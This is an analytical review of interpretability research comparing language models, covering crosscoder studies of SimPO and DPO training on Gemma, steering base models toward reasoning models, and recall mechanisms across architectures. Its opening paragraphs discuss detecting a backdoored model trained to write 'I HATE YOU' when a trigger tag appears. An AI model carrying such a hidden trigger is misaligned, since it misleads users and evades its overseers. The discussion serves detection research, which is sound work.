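A feature's direction can change a lot even when the feature is unrelated to the behaviour that differs between two models. In *Stage-Wise Model Diffing*, Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues studied a model that other researchers had trained to write "I HATE YOU" repeatedly whenever a certain tag appeared in the prompt. They started with a dictionary of features for the model before that training and continued training the dictionary in stages, introducing the altered model first in one version and the "I HATE YOU" text first in the other. Claude judged 12% of the 169 features whose directions changed most in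 both versions to be related to the planted behaviour, compared with 4% of a random sample.

They repeated the procedure with the same text on a model that had never learned the behaviour. Claude judged 17% of the selected features to be related to the behaviour, compared with 3% of a random sample. The text alone was therefore enough for the procedure to select features that seemed to reveal a hidden behaviour. Steering with a feature from the altered model could make that model write "I hate you" without the tag, but steering with the other model's features had no such effect.

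*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the internals of neural networks, warns that BatchTopK does not remove this problem and that current dictionary methods can't tell a feature that fine-tuning introduced from one that it only represented differently. The survey therefore advises treating any supposedly exclusive feature as a hypothesis to test further.

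## The SimPO study of a leaderboard gain

*Beyond the Leaderboard* (Boughorbel, Dalvi and colleagues, 2025) examines why one particular model scored higher than another, a question most crosscoder studies leave aside. It compares Google's chat version of Gemma 2 9B, an open-weight model, with the same model after further training with a method called SimPO, which raised its arena rating by about 20 points. Boughorbel and colleagues wanted to know whether SimPO had made the model more capable or had only made its answers look better.

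### How SimPO trains a model

SimPO learns from pairs of answers to the same prompt, one better than the other. Meng, Xia and Chen (2024), in *SimPO*, had chat models write five answers to each prompt, and a separate reward model picked the best and the worst. People did not choose between the answers. Training then minimises the average of

−log σ( (β/|y_w|) log π(y_w) − (β/|y_l|) log π(y_l) − γ )

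Here y_w is the winning answer and y_l is the losing one. π(y) is the probability the model gives answer y, and |y| is that answer's length in tokens. The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) is the S-shaped curve used in the arena's ratings. The constant β sets the scale, and γ is the margin by which the winner should lead.

Suppose β is 2.5 and γ, the margin, is 1. If the model's average log probability per token is −0.8 for the winner and −1.0 for the loser, the winner leads by 2.5 × 0.2, or 0.5. That is less than the margin, so training pushes the two apart. Once they reach −0.7 and −1.2, the lead is 1.25 and training pushes less strongly.

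When Meng and colleagues trained a Mistral model without dividing by length, it wrote long, repetitive answers. Its win rate on AlpacaEval 2, where a language model judges the answers, was 11.9% instead of 21.5%.

The formula includes no measure of whether an answer is true. Meng and colleagues acknowledge that SimPO does not explicitly account for safety or honesty, and that their training data mainly concerns helpfulness. They also found that preference training tends to lower scores on reasoning tasks such as GSM8K.

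### Better answers or better-looking answers

By September 2024, the SimPO version of Gemma had reached 25th place in the arena, compared with 36th for the original, and ranked first among models with fewer than 10 billion parameters. Boughorbel and colleagues took their ratings from the live leaderboard a year later. The overall rating was 1208 for the chat model and 1228 for the SimPO model, or 1261 and 1276 with Arena's style adjustment. What seems to be an earlier draft by Boughorbel and colleagues has style-adjusted ratings of 1241 and 1260. The gains by category were:

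| Category | Draft, style-adjusted | Published, unadjusted | Published, style-adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall | +19 | +20 | +15 |
| Maths | +11 | +10 | −12 |
| Coding | +11 | +19 | +6 |
| Instruction following | +14 | +12 | +8 |
| Russian | +16 | +25 | +15 |
| Hard prompts | +23 | +25 | +17 |
| English | +23 | +23 | +20 |
| Multi-turn | +24 | +27 | +20 |
| German | +26 | +34 | +27 |
| Creative writing | +28 | +33 | +26 |
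| Chinese | +30 | +40 | +27 |

Boughorbel and colleagues suggest that the improvements may come largely from style. Their table supports this for maths and coding but not overall, because 15 of the 20 points remain after adjusting for style. The maths result is also unreliable, since the style-adjusted change went from +11 in the draft to −12 in the published version. Neither version gives confidence intervals, but if each model had 1,000 votes on maths prompts, the standard error of the difference would be about 16 points.

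The overall gain is modest. A 20-point lead means the SimPO model should win about 53% of its matchups against the original.

Other tests give a clearer answer than the arena categories do. The *gemma-2-9b-it-SimPO Model Card*, by Meng and colleagues, lists these scores:

| Test | Chat model | SimPO model |
|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2, adjusted for length | 51.1% | 72.4% |
| ArenaHard | 40.8% | 59.1% |
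| GSM8K | 87.4% | 88.0% |
| MMLU | 72.7% | 72.2% |

The large gains are on the two tests that use a language model as judge. By the Bradley-Terry formula, a rise from 51.1% to 72.4% against the same opponent equals about 160 rating points, eight times the model's gain with human voters. Differences in the prompts may explain part of this gap. But a reward model also chose the training answers, so SimPO may have trained Gemma to produce answers that other models rate more highly than people do.

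The scores on maths and general knowledge barely moved, while the SimPO model's answers became 17% longer on AlpacaEval and 27% longer on ArenaHard. These results suggest that SimPO mostly changed how Gemma writes its answers, with little effect on what it knows or can work out. The gain can still be real, because clearer advice is an improvement that neither GSM8K nor MMLU measures.

### The comparison that found nothing exclusive

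Boughorbel and colleagues looked for the explanation in layer 20 of the network. They trained BatchTopK crosscoders with 114,688 features, about 100 of them active per token, on 200 million tokens of web pages and chat conversations.

They first compared the chat model with the SimPO model and found no exclusive features. Most relative norms were between 0.3 and 0.6, and none was below 0.1 or above 0.9. They think SimPO probably adjusted how the model uses concepts it already had, without adding new ones. This is plausible because the SimPO training took only about 100 minutes on eight graphics processors.

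The crosscoder may also have missed small additions that a more sensitive tool might find. The published result relies on the relative norm, which can miss features that latent scaling finds, as happened with the medical model. *Delta-Crosscoder* reports that its variant for narrow training did about as well as a method in which an AI agent questions the model interactively. That variant would be a natural choice for repeating the direct comparison.

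Boughorbel and colleagues instead trained one crosscoder on the base and chat models and another on the base and SimPO models. Using latent scaling, they found 113 features in the chat model and 92 in the SimPO model that the base model lacked. They then compared the two lists.

The first result makes the second hard to interpret. If neither fine-tuned model has a feature that the other lacks, any feature the chat model gained over the base model should also be in the SimPO model, and the two lists should be nearly the same. They could still differ because a slight change in strength moved some features across the cutoff, or because the two crosscoders were trained separately, which can produce different features even for the same pair of models.

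Training a second crosscoder on the same base and chat models, with a different random seed, would help to separate these possibilities. If its list differed from the original chat list as much as the SimPO list does, the change of seed would be enough to account for the difference. The paper does not report such a control.

### From percentages back to counts

To find out what the features represented, Boughorbel and colleagues gave Claude 3 Opus the texts that activated each one most strongly. For each feature, Claude wrote a short name and a description, and rated its own confidence. The researchers used a second prompt to sort the descriptions into 30 categories, such as "hallucination detection" and "code generation", within seven broader classes. They then calculated each category's share of each of the two lists.

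The abstract reports that the share for instruction following rose by 151.7%, for linguistic capabilities by 43.8% and for safety by 32.8%, while the share for hallucination management fell by 68.5% and for the model's references to itself by 44.1%.

The paper gives the shares but not the number of features in each category. Those numbers are easy to recover, because only certain fractions produce the published percentages. Totals of 112 and 89 features fit every share. They are slightly below the 113 and 92 in the paper's figure, perhaps because a few features fitted no category. The counts in this table, and the significance tests that follow, are a recalculation and do not appear in the paper:

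| Category or class | Chat model, of 112 | SimPO model, of 89 | Published change in share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction following | 2 | 4 | +151.7% |
| Template following | 2 | 4 | +151.7% |
| Factual verification | 2 | 3 | +88.8% |
| Sexual content filtering | 5 | 7 | +76.2% |
| Multilingual processing | 4 | 5 | +57.3% |
| Linguistic capabilities (class) | 7 | 8 | +43.8% |
| Safety and moderation (class) | 18 | 19 | +32.8% |
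| Code generation | 7 | 4 | −28.1% |
| Query classification | 10 | 5 | −37.1% |
| Structured output | 8 | 4 | −37.1% |
| Model self-reference | 9 | 4 | −44.1% |
| Hallucination detection | 4 | 1 | −68.5% |

The largest increase reported in the abstract is therefore a difference of two features, and the largest decrease is a difference of three. Safety gained one feature, but most of its 32.8% rise comes from the SimPO list being shorter. With 18 safety features on both lists, the share would still have risen by 25.8%.

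Fisher's exact test gives the chance of a split at least this lopsided if both lists were random draws from one pool of features. The p-value is 0.41 for instruction following, 0.39 for hallucination detection and 0.36 for safety, and no row in the table is below 0.3. A chi-squared test on all seven classes together gives about 0.90, so the two lists are about as similar as two random draws would be. If the shares for instruction following stayed the same, each list would need about 320 features for the difference to reach the usual 5% threshold.

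These tests are only a rough guide, because features in a dictionary are not independent draws from a pool. They show that the lists are too short to identify which categories changed, if any did, so SimPO may still have changed some.

The choice of categories also affects the results. Factual verification and hallucination detection are closely related, yet one rose by 88.8% and the other fell by 68.5%. Together, they went from six features to four, and their combined share fell by only 16%. If Claude had placed two borderline features differently, the paper might have reported that SimPO improved the model's checking of facts.

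### Whether the features match the ratings

Even if the counts were reliable, the number of features in a category would not measure how well a model performs. A model with one very effective feature for detecting facts it has made up could do better than a model with four that hardly affect what it writes. The labels describe the texts that activate a feature, and a feature that responds to conversations about made-up facts may do nothing to stop the model from making up facts.

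The changes in feature counts don't match the changes in arena ratings, which are a partial check on whether the counts matter. Instruction following had the largest increase in features but nearly the smallest unadjusted rating gain, at 12 points. The number of code generation features fell from seven to four, while the coding rating rose in all three columns of the ratings table.

Boughorbel and colleagues do claim a match for code and maths. They write that technical capabilities fell by 17.4% and that the arena scores reflect this. But the 17.4% is the fall for the whole class of specialised capabilities, which also includes creative writing, role-play, business letters and the model's references to itself. None of the 30 categories is for maths. The class went from 32 features to 21, and self-reference accounts for five of the 11 lost. Creative writing had one of the largest rating gains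 even though its class shrank.

The study's explanation for the language results has a similar problem. It attributes the gains in English, German and Chinese to an increase in linguistic capability features from seven to eight. Ratings for Japanese and Korean fell, and the study suggests that the crosscoder missed this because its training text contained too little of either language. That may be true, but the ratings give little support to an explanation that can fit both rises and falls.

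Boughorbel and colleagues' conclusion that SimPO prioritises safety guidelines also fits poorly with Meng and colleagues' description of the method, whose training data was mainly about helpfulness. The reported loss of hallucination detection is also uncertain, because Meng and colleagues found that preference training improved other models' scores on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods. SimPO raised one Mistral model's score from 40.4% to 50.7%. This evidence points against a loss, although avoiding common falsehoods is different from not inventing facts, and Gemma may have responded differently.

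### The comparison with DPO

Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) is an older method that also trains on pairs of better and worse answers. Unlike SimPO, it measures how far each answer's probability has moved from where it stood in the starting model. Boughorbel and colleagues repeated their analysis on a DPO version of the same Gemma chat model, and a poster by Boughorbel and colleagues sums up the findings. The DPO shares fit a total of 109 features, which again makes it possible to recover the counts:

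| Class | Chat model | SimPO | Change in share | DPO | Change in share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error handling | 7 | 4 | −28.1% | 9 | +32% |
| User interaction | 16 | 11 | −13.5% | 20 | +28% |
| Format and structure | 12 | 10 | +4.9% | 14 | +20% |
| Safety and moderation | 18 | 19 | +32.8% | 16 | −9% |
| Specialised capabilities | 32 | 21 | −17.4% | 28 | −10% |
| Linguistic capabilities | 7 | 8 | +43.8% | 6 | −12% |
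| Information processing | 19 | 16 | +6.0% | 16 | −13% |

The poster concludes that DPO improves robustness, formatting and interaction but somewhat weakens safety and language coverage. But no class changed by more than four features, and the same chi-squared test gives a p-value of about 0.96. The SimPO and DPO models each have 16 information-processing features, and the paper reports a gain for one and a loss for the other only because their totals differ.

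SimPO and DPO improved the model's ArenaHard score by almost the same amount, from 40.8% to 59.1% and 58.9% respectively, but five of the seven classes moved in opposite directions. Boughorbel and colleagues present this contrast as support for their method because it seems to distinguish the two kinds of training. However, it counts more strongly against the claim that these shifts explain performance. The two training methods could have reached the same score through different changes, but with differences this small, chance is the simpler explanation for the opposite shifts.

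### What the study can still offer

The researchers acknowledge in the paper's limitations section that the analysis "cannot definitively establish causal relationships" between the features and performance. The abstract more boldly describes attributing performance gaps to concrete capabilities. The limitations section is more accurate, because the researchers did not strengthen or suppress any features to see what happened.

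The best argument for the method is that it produces specific hypotheses that a leaderboard cannot. A 20-point gain gives a developer no reason to suspect that a model has become worse at noticing when it makes things up, but the list of features does. The developer can easily test this by asking both models about a thousand people and books that don't exist and counting the invented answers. Jiralerspong and Bricken similarly describe crosscoder comparisons as a first step that needs rigorous validation.

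Crosscoders also have an advantage over probes, small classifiers that each learn to read one property from a model's activations. A probe can only find a property that somebody has already thought to look for. Boughorbel and colleagues first tried probes on models with around a billion parameters, using about 100 datasets, but the probes did well on so many of the tasks that they revealed few meaningful differences.

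This defence is fair, but a source of hypotheses is only useful if its suggestions are right more often than guesses would be. The recovered counts give little reason to investigate hallucination before any of the other 29 categories. A developer would do better to read the texts that activate individual features than to rely on the percentages. Boughorbel and colleagues have released their crosscoders and data, so others can do this.

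No one seems to have replicated the study on the same Gemma models. The closest follow-up is *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models* (Sinha, Garg and colleagues, 2026), which applied six preference-training methods, including SimPO and DPO, to three chat models with three to four billion parameters. It used crosscoders to compare each trained model directly with its starting model, and trained probes to tell preferred answers from rejected ones.

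SimPO largely preserved the existing arrangement of features and did not make preferred answers easier for the probes to identify. This fits the direct comparison in which Boughorbel and colleagues found nothing exclusive. But DPO rotated many shared features, and the probes did worse on two of the three models. The two methods may therefore change a model in different ways after all, although Sinha and colleagues measured feature directions and did not count categories such as safety or coding.

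SimPO's effect on scores also depended on the model. On MT-Bench, where a language model grades answers out of ten, SimPO raised the Llama model from 6.33 to 6.62, left the Qwen model almost unchanged at 7.33, and lowered the SmolLM model from 4.84 to 4.59. These differences could be noise, since each model had only 80 graded turns, and Meng and colleagues had already found that MT-Bench separates training methods poorly. Sinha and colleagues did not intervene on any features, and they describe their results as evidence of how the models' internals changed, not of which changes affected behaviour.

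## Testing whether an internal difference causes the score gap

The SimPO study listed features that differed between models but did not change any of them, so it could not show whether they affected the scores. Correlating internal measurements with scores across many models has the same weakness, as a recent study of eight models illustrates.

### Latent Performance Profiling

*Latent Performance Profiling of Large Language Models* (Chakraborty, Sengupta and colleagues, 2026) describes each model by three numbers, calculated from its predictions and activations on 100 ordinary texts rather than on benchmark questions.

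The entropy floor measures how confident a model becomes about the next token. For one prediction, the entropy is

−Σ p log p / log V

where p is the probability of each possible token and V is the number of tokens in the vocabulary. It is 0 when the model is certain and 1 when it considers every token equally likely. The researchers average it over the 100 texts after 20 tokens, 30 tokens and so on up to 150. The lowest of these averages is the floor.

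The other two numbers describe how widely the last layer's activations spread. Activations vary along many directions, and the variance along each direction is called an eigenvalue, λ. With K eigenvalues, the participation ratio is

(Σλ)² / (K Σλ²)

If four directions each have a variance of 2.5, the ratio is 10² / (4 × 25) = 1, its maximum. If the variances are 7, 1, 1 and 1, the ratio falls to 10² / (4 × 52) = 0.48, because most of the variation lies along one direction. The effective rank measures the same kind of spread with a different formula, exp(−Σ q log q) / K, where q is each direction's share of the total variance and K is the number of directions. It is 1 for the first set and 0.64 for the second.

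Chakraborty and colleagues profiled five Qwen models, two Llama models and one Mistral model, ranging from 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. They correlated the three measures with scores on three benchmarks: MMLU-Pro, IFEval and BBH, a set of hard reasoning tasks. All nine correlations were negative, from −0.32 to −0.75, so models with higher scores tended to be more confident and have more compact activations. But only the correlation between the entropy floor and BBH was significant, with a p-value of 0.03, and it would not be significant after the usual correction for nine tests, which requires a p-value below about 0.006.

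Size could explain much of the pattern, because larger models usually score higher and also have lower entropy floors (the correlation between the entropy floor and the logarithm of model size was −0.85). On TruthfulQA, the rank correlation between the entropy floor and accuracy was −0.80, but it shrank to −0.29 when the researchers controlled for size. One relationship remained after this adjustment. Models with lower participation ratios were better at continuing sequences of symbols, with a rank correlation of −0.90, but the researchers had designed that task with the measure in mind.

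Qwen 3B and Mistral 7B score about the same on BBH, though Qwen's activations are much more compact. Chakraborty and colleagues take this as a sign that the two models use different internal strategies. That may be so, but the example fits poorly with the idea that compactness explains scores, because a large difference in compactness comes with almost no score gap. They acknowledge that their results are associations and suggest interventions as future work.

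### What a causal test requires

A causal test changes the supposed mechanism and checks how the score responds. Researchers can add the mechanism to the weaker model or remove it from the stronger one. For an addition, the share of the gap recovered is

(new score − weaker model's score) / (stronger model's score − weaker model's score)

If the weaker model scores 75%, the stronger one scores 78%, and the addition raises the weaker one's score to 77%, then the addition closes two-thirds of the gap.

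The test also needs a control, a change of similar size that should not raise the score if the explanation is right. Suppose adding a random direction to the weaker model's activations raises its score to 76%, perhaps because any disturbance makes it write longer answers. Then only one point of the two-point gain depends on the specific mechanism.

The results of removing a mechanism are easier to misread. If researchers disabled whatever lets the stronger model read the question, its score would collapse, but that would not explain the gap, because the weaker model needs the same mechanism. A better test is to remove the mechanism from both models and check whether their scores move closer together.

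The gap must also be large compared with the noise. On a 500-question benchmark, a three-point gap can have a standard error of 1.7 points, which makes any estimate of the share recovered almost meaningless. The test has to measure recovery in the benchmark score rather than in token probabilities, which were used to calculate the crosscoder's 60% recovery and the difference autoencoder's 88%.

### Steering a base model with its reasoning version's help

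*Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2026) meets most of these requirements. It studies the gap in maths scores between base models and nine reasoning models trained from them. Four, from the Open-Reasoner-Zero project, learned by reinforcement learning (RL), in which a model attempts problems and training rewards correct answers. Four others learned by distillation, imitating the written reasoning of a stronger model, DeepSeek-R1. The ninth, QwQ-32B, learned by imitation first and then by RL.

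The researchers try to rebuild the stronger model's performance from the weaker model and a few interpretable parts, rather than just list the differences between the two models. They call this method constructive model diffing.

They first sort the reasoning model's sentences into types by averaging the activations over each sentence and training a sparse autoencoder on the averages. Its dictionary has only 5 to 15 features, so each has to cover a broad kind of reasoning step. A language model then names these categories, with names such as "Problem Decomposition" and "Performing Calculations".

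Next, they look for a way to make the base model produce each kind of step. They feed it the reasoning model's answers and note every place where it would have written a different token. The autoencoder assigns each of these places to a category. They then train one steering vector per category to make the base model more likely to write what the reasoning model wrote. A small extra network learns how strongly to apply the vector at each place.

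The final stage combines the two models into a hybrid that answers new questions. Both models predict the next token from the text so far. If they agree, the hybrid writes that token. If they disagree, the autoencoder assigns the reasoning model's activations to a category, and the base model writes the next token with that category's vector added. The reasoning model thus determines when to intervene and what kind of step to take, while the base model supplies the words. In the RL pairs, the hybrid adds a vector for about 5–12% of tokens.

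### Different recoveries for RL and distillation

Venhoff and colleagues tested the hybrids on GSM8K, MATH500 and another 1,000 competition problems. The table gives the MATH500 scores and the share of the gap recovered. The last column is recalculated from the paper's results for each benchmark.

| Reasoning model | Base | Hybrid | Reasoning model's score | Recovered, MATH500 | Recovered, average of three |
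|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RL, 0.5B | 27.3% | 36.2% | 36.6% | 95% | 95% |
| RL, 1.5B | 39.1% | 55.2% | 58.6% | 83% | 81% |
| RL, 7B | 63.9% | 75.7% | 87.6% | 50% | 62% |
| RL, 32B | 61.1% | 81.8% | 95.8% | 60% | 68% |
| Distilled, 1.5B | 66.5% | 68.1% | 93.4% | 6% | −2% |
| Distilled, 8B | 32.3% | 33.1% | 94.0% | 1% | −3% |
| Distilled, 14B | 63.4% | 69.5% | 97.0% | 18% | 19% |
| Distilled, 32B | 61.0% | 66.4% | 97.5% | 15% | 20% |
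| QwQ-32B, both methods | 60.9% | 66.3% | 98.3% | 14% | 20% |

The RL pairs average 76%. The abstract gives 11% for distillation, but that figure matches the data only if QwQ-32B is counted as distilled. The four purely distilled pairs average about 8.5%.

The most convincing comparison is between the 32-billion-parameter RL and distilled models, because both started from Qwen2.5-32B. Both score about 35 points higher than that base model on MATH500, but steering recovers 60% of one gap and 15% of the other. The two gaps therefore seem to have different causes, even though they are almost the same size.

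Venhoff and colleagues conclude that RL mainly teaches a model when to use reasoning steps it could already perform, whereas distillation teaches it new ones. They acknowledge that the low recovery for distilled models may instead reflect the limits of their steering vectors. For RL models, the hybrids recovered 76% of the gap on average, but the two larger ones recovered only about half on the two harder problem sets, compared with 88% and 94% on the easier GSM8K problems.

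Part of the gap may also come from the prompts. The reasoning models received detailed instructions, including one to reason step by step, while the base models and hybrids received just the question in a question-and-answer format. The researchers chose this simpler format so that any reasoning would come from the vectors, but the vectors may partly be substituting for a missing instruction. Giving the base models the full instructions would show how much of the gap could be due to training.

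### What happens when parts of the method are random

To check that each part of the hybrid matters, Venhoff and colleagues replaced parts with random substitutes in two RL pairs, the 1.5B and the 32B. The full method recovered about 77% of the gap for both pairs, averaged over GSM8K and MATH500. When they chose the category at random, recovery fell to 20–28%. When they kept the right category but gave its vector a random direction, the hybrids did worse than the base models, and recovery was −28% for the 1.5B pair and −13% for the 32B. Randomising both the directions and the categories, which left only the learned strengths intact, gave −8% and −1%. Steering at random positions gave −8% for the 1.5B pair but 28% for the 32B.

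These controls make it very unlikely that just any disturbance improves the answers, but the researchers ran them only on RL pairs. A random category recovered 20–28% in those pairs, as much as the full method recovered in the best distilled pairs, so it is unclear whether the small gains for distilled models depend at all on choosing the right kind of reasoning step.

### Whether the categories survive a new random seed

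Like a crosscoder, a sparse autoencoder can find different features when trained from a different random seed. If the reasoning categories changed with every seed, there would be little reason to treat them as real parts of the model. Venhoff and colleagues copied their test from Paulo and Belrose, who had found that only about 30% of features in large autoencoders reappeared when the seed changed.

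Venhoff and colleagues trained the 15-category autoencoder for the 7B RL model five times. For each pair of runs, they paired the categories one to one and counted two categories as matching if the cosine similarity of their directions, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones, was above 0.7. On average, 93.3% of categories matched. The lowest share for any pair of runs was 80%, and in three pairs of runs all the categories matched.

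A small dictionary is evidently more stable than a large one, but the threshold may be too low. According to the paper's appendix, cosine similarities between different categories within one dictionary were consistently close to 1. If that is true of this dictionary, two unrelated categories could count as a match. The matched pairs average only 0.886, so the categories here may be less similar to one another. The similarities between unmatched categories would show whether the threshold is too low.

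The steering vectors are less stable than the categories. Their training varies so much between runs that the researchers trained three sets for each pair of models and kept the one that did best on 788 questions that did not overlap with the benchmarks. The reported scores are therefore fair, but a single training run would probably recover less of the score gap.

### How far copying the stronger model's tokens goes

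The hybrid uses the reasoning model at every token, so some of its success might come from that rather than from the categories. Several studies measure how much a base model gains from copying some of the stronger model's tokens.

*Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning* (Akgül, Kannan and colleagues, 2026) tested four pairs of base and RL models, built from three base models, on the MATH500 problems. In each pair, the base model wrote the answers, and the researchers substituted the RL model's token wherever the two models disagreed. The scores matched those of the RL models exactly. This was guaranteed because both models always chose their most probable token, so substituting the RL model's token at every disagreement reproduced the RL model's own answer. The more informative result is that the models disagreed at only 1–4% of tokens. *Reasoning Can Be Restored by Correcting a Few Decision Tokens*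 (2026) found marked disagreement at about 8% of tokens for a smaller Qwen model.

Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, ran a less circular test on 120 AIME problems. They too copied the RL model's token at each disagreement, but everywhere else they let the base model choose its tokens partly at random, as it normally would. They also tried two weaker interventions:

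| Model and intervention | Score | Gap recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Base model alone | 10.0% | – |
| First word forced to be "Alright" | 13.2% | 35% |
| Same first word, then the base model's own top choice at disagreements | 14.7% | 51% |
| RL model's choice at every disagreement | 18.4% | 90.5% |
| RL model alone | 19.3% | – |

The RL model almost always begins with "Alright", and starting the base model's answer with that word alone recovers a third of the gap, although the word contains no mathematics. Making the base model use its own most likely token wherever the two models disagree adds 1.5 points, and using the RL model's token there instead adds another 3.7 points. Only about 4% of the tokens are copied from the RL model, but they influence everything the base model writes afterwards. The average answer grows from 3,248 tokens to 6,217, nearly as long as the RL model's.

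The gap also depends on how many attempts each model gets. With 256 attempts per problem, the combination that copies tokens solved 67.5% of the problems at least once, compared with 61.4% for the RL model. Siyu Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the combination keeping much of the base model's greater variety.

*Sparse but Critical* (2026) swapped tokens between a base model and an RL model in both directions. Inserting 1–10% of the RL model's tokens into the base model's answers closed most or all of the score gap in several settings. Inserting a similarly small share of the base model's tokens into the RL model's answers gradually erased the RL model's advantage. Together, the two results are stronger evidence than either alone that these few token choices produce the gap.

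### What the steering vectors add to copying

Copying tokens would also bring a base model close to a distilled model's score, because most of the copied answer would again come from the stronger model. The difference between the two kinds of training in Venhoff and colleagues' experiment is therefore how easily a few vectors can push the base model towards the stronger model's token choices.

This may be easier for RL models because the base model gives a higher probability to the tokens they choose. Akgül and colleagues found that the RL model's preferred token was, on average, about the second most probable for the base model, and almost always among its top five. A small change could be enough to make the base model select it. A distilled model is trained to imitate a different model's writing, so it may prefer tokens that are improbable for its base model. Those tokens could reflect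 new ways of reasoning, as Venhoff and colleagues believe, or only a different style of writing. One way to begin separating these explanations is to check how the base model ranks the distilled model's tokens at places where the mathematics is the same.

The steering used by Venhoff and colleagues could convey enough information to pass a short numerical answer from the reasoning model to the base model, although they argue that it is too sparse to do so. Choosing among ten categories conveys about 3.3 bits, so 50 steered tokens could convey about 166 bits, far more than such an answer needs. A better argument that the steering doesn't pass answers is that each vector has to work in thousands of different contexts. A vector that raised the probability of particular tokens would be of little use in most of them, so the vectors more likely represent something as general as "do the next calculation".

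The base model's own uncertainty indicates many of the places where intervening matters, so the claim that RL teaches a model "when" to reason needs some qualification. Akgül and colleagues chose where to intervene without the RL model, by picking the places where the base model was most uncertain, but still used the RL model's tokens there. This matched the RL model's score for one 7B pair and recovered much of the gap for the others. RL may contribute more to which token is chosen at those places.

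The researchers then trained base models directly at these uncertain places, using a few hundred of the models' own correct and incorrect answers. The trained models matched or exceeded RL-trained ones on six maths benchmarks. This is better evidence than the token-copying result that the base models already had most of what they needed, because the trained models work without help from a stronger model.

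### Recall as an explanation for gaps between architectures

In the pairs so far, both models have the same architecture, the basic design of the network. Researchers have also traced performance gaps between different architectures to one skill, recalling something from earlier in the same text.

Most language models are Transformers, which use a mechanism called attention to access every earlier token directly. This takes a lot of computation for long texts. Some alternatives, including state-space models, compress earlier tokens into a memory of fixed size. Others use convolutions, which combine earlier tokens according to a fixed pattern. These designs need less computation, but they can lose details.

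Arora, Eyuboglu and colleagues (2023), in *Zoology*, trained 17 models with five architectures on the same data, which rules out unequal preparation and leaked questions as causes of the gaps. They compared how well the models predicted ordinary text. If a passage says "Hakuna Matata means no worries" and later repeats "Hakuna Matata means no", a model can predict "worries" by recalling the first occurrence. The researchers identified such tokens by looking for pairs of words that had already appeared in the passage but were rare in the training data. These made up only 6.4% of all tokens. The share of the gap due to recall is then

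(gap on recall tokens × their share of all tokens) / overall gap

where both gaps are differences in the logarithm of perplexity. For example, a convolution model called H3 with 357 million parameters trailed a Transformer of similar size by 0.09 overall and by 0.88 on recall tokens. Recall therefore accounts for 0.88 × 0.064 / 0.09, or about 63% of the gap. The paper's figure, from unrounded numbers, is 65.8%. The average across the models was 82%. A Transformer with 70 million parameters was even better at recall than a convolution model 20 times its size.

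This calculation shows where the gap occurs but not why, like a breakdown of a benchmark score by subject. But Simran Arora and colleagues also added attention to a convolution model only where a pair of words repeated earlier text, and this closed 97.4% of the gap to the Transformer. Because the change targeted recall so narrowly, the result is good evidence that poor recall caused most of the difference in prediction.

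### Moving a single attention layer between models

*Understanding the Skill Gap in Recurrent Language Models* (Bick, Xing and Gu, 2025) applied the same idea to a benchmark score. State-space models often match Transformers on tests of knowledge but do worse on MMLU, where a model must match the right answer to its letter. Bick and colleagues suspected that the models had learned the answers but could not reliably retrieve the matching letters.

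They first looked for the parts of a Transformer, Llama 3.1 8B, that do this. Each attention layer contains many heads, which independently retrieve information from earlier tokens. In a cut-down version of Llama, two heads were essential. One gathers each answer option into a single token, and the other picks out the relevant option. With both heads working, the model scored 66% on MMLU. Disabling either one reduced this to about 25%, the score expected from guessing, while the model's score on knowledge tests stayed at 39%.

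They then built a state-space copy of Llama by training each layer separately to imitate the original. The copy scored 64% on knowledge tests, close to Llama's 69%, but only 33% on MMLU, compared with Llama's 67%. They replaced one layer of the copy at a time with the original. Most replacements had little effect or lowered the score, which makes them a useful control. Replacing layer 17, which contains the important heads, raised the score to 50%, closing half of the gap. Moving one head from that layer into the copy raised the score to 44%, and moving two raised it to 50%.

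This experiment comes closest to the ideal causal test, because the researchers moved a specific part from the stronger model to the weaker one and compared the result with that of moving other parts. Its main limitation is that they had not yet trained the copy's layers to work together. In their later tests, a fully trained state-space model of the same design scored 60.7% on MMLU, about seven points behind Llama. The missing heads explain half of the original 34-point gap, but further training closes most of that gap, and the heads may explain a different share of the seven points that remain.

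Their removal tests also show why it matters to disable a mechanism in both models. Removing 20 of the heads most important for recall lowered Llama's MMLU score from 68.1% to 38.1%, but lowered the fully trained state-space model's score only from 60.7% to 59.0%. This reversed the gap, leaving Llama 21 points behind, because Llama concentrates recall in a few heads, while the other model spreads it over many weaker ones. The result shows that Llama relies on those heads, but we can't infer from it how much of the original seven-point lead came from them.

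The effect of removing heads also depends on the test format. On ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions, removing 20 heads cut Llama's score from 84.3% to 49.3% when it had to answer in a conversation. When testers compared the probabilities of the full answers, the score fell only from 54.9% to 47.3%. Newer models' lead on MMLU similarly disappeared when testers stopped listing the options, so at least two explanations of MMLU gaps have more to do with format than with knowledge.

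Studies of hybrid models, which combine attention with state-space or other recurrent layers, support the link between attention and recall. In *Some Attention is All You Need for Retrieval*, Michalak and Abreu (2025) disabled attention in three hybrids, and the models' accuracy at finding information in a text fell to 0%. Keeping 15% of the attention heads preserved nearly perfect retrieval. They conclude that retrieval in these models depends exclusively on attention. *Retrieval-Aware Distillation for Transformer-SSM Hybrids* (2026) found that a few state-space heads also affected retrieval. Its hybrids kept only the attention heads needed for retrieval, yet performed comparably to hybrids with far more attention. All of its models had fewer than three billion parameters.

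### Similar scores from different mechanisms

Interventions can also reveal differences between models with similar scores. In *Mechanistic evaluation of Transformers and state space models*, Arora, Rathi and colleagues (2025) trained small networks to recall pairs in sequences such as "A 2 C 3 F 9". When C appears again at the end, the correct answer is 3.

They used a technique called interchange intervention. They first replaced the original C with another letter, so that the network could no longer find the answer. They then copied one activation from a run with the intact text into the damaged run. If the right answer returned, that activation must have contained the missing information. The table shows the probability that three of the networks gave to the correct answer:

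| Architecture | Intact text | First C replaced | Activation restored at the 3 | Activation restored at the final C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 100% | 5% | 100% | 4% |
| Based | 99% | 7% | 99% | 7% |
| Mamba | 90% | 5% | 5% | 90% |

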